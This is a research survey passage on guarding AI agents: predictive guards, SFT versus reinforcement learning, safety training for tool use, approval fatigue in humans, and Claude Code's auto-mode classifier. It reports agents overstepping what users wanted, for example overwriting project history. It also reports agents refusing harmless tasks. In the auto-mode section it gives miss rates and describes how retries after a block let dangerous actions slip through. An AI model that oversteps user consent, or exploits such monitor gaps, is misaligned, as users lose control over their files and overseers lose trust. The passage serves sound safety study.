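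The researchers tested the world model on 204 recorded runs, half of which contained a danger. It classified 69.6% correctly. The published rates imply that it flagged 81 of the 102 dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 41 of the 102 safe ones. An earlier guard, OS-Sentinel, flagged 83 dangerous runs but also 54 safe ones.

These figures come from judging complete recordings, which is easier than judging an action in advance. The world model also did poorly at locating the first unsafe step, scoring 0.361 on a scale where the exact step scores 1 and a guess five or more steps away scores 0. A guard that was always three steps off would score 0.4, and a guard three steps late could not stop a money transfer made in the first unsafe step.

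Yu and colleagues then let three agents attempt 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. They combine the results into weighted scores, from which the underlying percentages can be worked out:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without guard | High-risk tasks completed, with guard | Low-risk tasks completed, without guard | Low-risk tasks completed, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
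| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

The guard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions. It also blocked about a quarter of the harmless tasks that the two stronger agents would otherwise have finished, partly because a single false alarm ends the whole task.

Each check took about 1.7 seconds, a delay that hardly matters when an agent is filling in a form. The average task still became slightly shorter, at 3.35 minutes instead of 3.49, because the guard stopped some tasks early.

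### Whether the prediction is what helps

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined why such guards work when they do. In one setting, the agent could consult a prediction and ignore it. In another, a guard checked the agent's actions and blocked those with a dangerous forecast, after which the agent could propose something else. The table shows the results of this second setting on office-style digital workflows, with scores from 0 to 100:

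| Agent | Safety without prediction | Safety with blocking | Task completion without prediction | Task completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on the digital workflows, a better result than the paper's title suggests. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a language model. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely with blocking rose clearly for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. Optional advice had no consistent effect, changing the safety score on the digital workflows by between −3.4 and +2.6 points.

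The researchers then altered the guard's feedback to the Qwen agent. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text raised the safety score to 88.6 but lowered task completion to 71.9. Completely inverting the feedback raised safety to 90.1 and lowered completion to 13.7. An agent that completes almost no tasks breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone does not show that the guard detected any danger.

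Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with the real result of each action, which they got by running the action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts. Knowing exactly what the next step does is not enough if the harm comes later, and the exact Atari shields had the same weakness.

Forecasts further ahead were less reliable, but overall accuracy could still be high when most actions were harmless. A forecast also has to be compared with a rule. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a similar guard for computer agents, found that the guard was limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written safety policy.

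### Imitation and reinforcement learning on new rules

Developers train language models on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning applied to text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from rewards for its own answers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two on a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time. The table shows the results under the new rules, as the share of games solved or of navigation steps answered correctly:

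| Task | Before either method | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse at every task once the rules changed. It did worse at navigation because a model that keeps answering with compass directions gets almost every step wrong. Reinforcement learning helped, but in the card game the gain was only three or four percentage points.

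The experiment does not show that demonstrations are unnecessary, because the "before" model had already been through some SFT. When the researchers left this out, reinforcement learning failed completely because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. Too much SFT also caused problems that reinforcement learning could not repair.

The reinforcement learner also had the advantage of a checking program that gave it feedback on whether an answer was right and let it try again. With the same amount of computation, ten rounds of checking improved the card-game result under new rules by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for one round.

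*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of SFT's failure to training on one fixed set of instructions. If a king is worth 10 in every example, the model can ignore the sentence that states its value. This is causal confusion, as with the brightness input that ALVINN could have copied. When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on their tests.

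The amount of data also matters. A reinforcement learner produces many attempts during training, while SFT often has fewer examples. When Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same budget of attempts in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and better with a careful mixture of data sources.

So the criticism that imitators fail in new situations applies more to narrow demonstrations than to imitation itself. But these studies measured reasoning and navigation, and an agent that copes well with a new card rule may not recognise a new kind of danger.

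### Training agents to use tools safely

Demonstrations of safe tool use, like recordings of good driving, rarely show how to recover from a mistake. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) start from the agent's own failures. A checking program finds runs in which the agent did something unsafe or refused a harmless task, and these are turned into corrected examples. The agent first learns from these examples through supervised training, then trains further with an optimisation method that balances safety against usefulness.

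Like DAgger, the method trains the agent on situations that its own mistakes led to, but it does not need an expert to supply the corrections. Compared with strong alternatives, it reduced the success rate of attacks by 33.5% and compliance with harmful requests by 82.6%, while preserving useful behaviour. Because a checking program replaces the demonstrator, the agent receives no correction for kinds of failure that the program does not detect.

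Other developers put penalties directly into the reward. An agent that searches the web, for instance, can give a harmless final answer after making a dangerous search. *SafeSearch* (2025) therefore scores the searches as well. In simplified form, the safety reward is

*r = r*answer + *λ* Σ *v*(*q*),

where *v*(*q*) is positive for a safe search and negative for an unsafe one. Suppose a good answer earns 1, a safe search 0.2 and an unsafe one −1, with *λ* = 0.5. Three safe searches bring the total to 1.3. If one of the three is unsafe, the total is 0.7.

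*RUBAS* (2026) scores whole runs on whether the agent used suitable tools, gave them safe inputs, replied safely, and helped the user. Across several tests and base models, this scoring made agents safer without making them less useful, and they invented fewer facts.

A penalty can also teach an agent when to ask for permission. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward rules require the agent to ask for approval before certain sensitive tool calls but forbid it from asking when the tool is harmless, since needless questions use up the user's attention.

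The *Pong* agent gradually forgot what it had learned from penalties, but language-model agents may retain more of their safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that agents trained for safety with emulated tools kept 84% of their safety gains after further training for helpfulness alone. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one kind of further training, and a language model did the scoring. Training also doesn't block an unsafe action if the agent still chooses one.

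### How people answer approval requests

The usual safeguard while an agent works is a person who approves its actions. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its original default mode, it asked the user first. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

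A high approval rate could mean that almost all the commands were harmless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were joining an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

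The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. But low stakes alone do not easily explain a decline within the same kind of session, and the decline is consistent with the worry that supervisors of robots lose concentration when they rarely have to intervene.

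Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at least once used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, leaves most approvals to a language model, which has the same role as the Blocker in the Atari games. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. A fast filter screens all other actions, and if it flags one as possibly dangerous, the model examines that action again, this time reasoning step by step.

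The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
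|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

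Even at 0.4%, an agent that takes 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one needless block. Unlike the phone guard, auto mode lets the agent try another approach after a block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. Further attempts give dangerous actions more chances to get through. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions independently each time, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has detected a danger once is likely to detect it again.

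The classifier blocked many more of the study's dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 89%, and its success rate did not fall in longer sessions. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed.

However, a classifier's score depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many were file edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, whereas ambiguous ones are harder for a classifier to judge. They would also be harder for a person, so the outside test does not show that a person would do better.

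Auto mode's safety rules are easier to inspect than the Atari Blocker's because they are written in ordinary language. They include more than 20 default reasons to block an action, and users can read and change them. But a neural network still decides whether a rule applies, so reading the rules would not have revealed the mistakes about consent.

The saving in human time is large. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Human attention is probably more useful for reviewing plans than for approving single actions, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.
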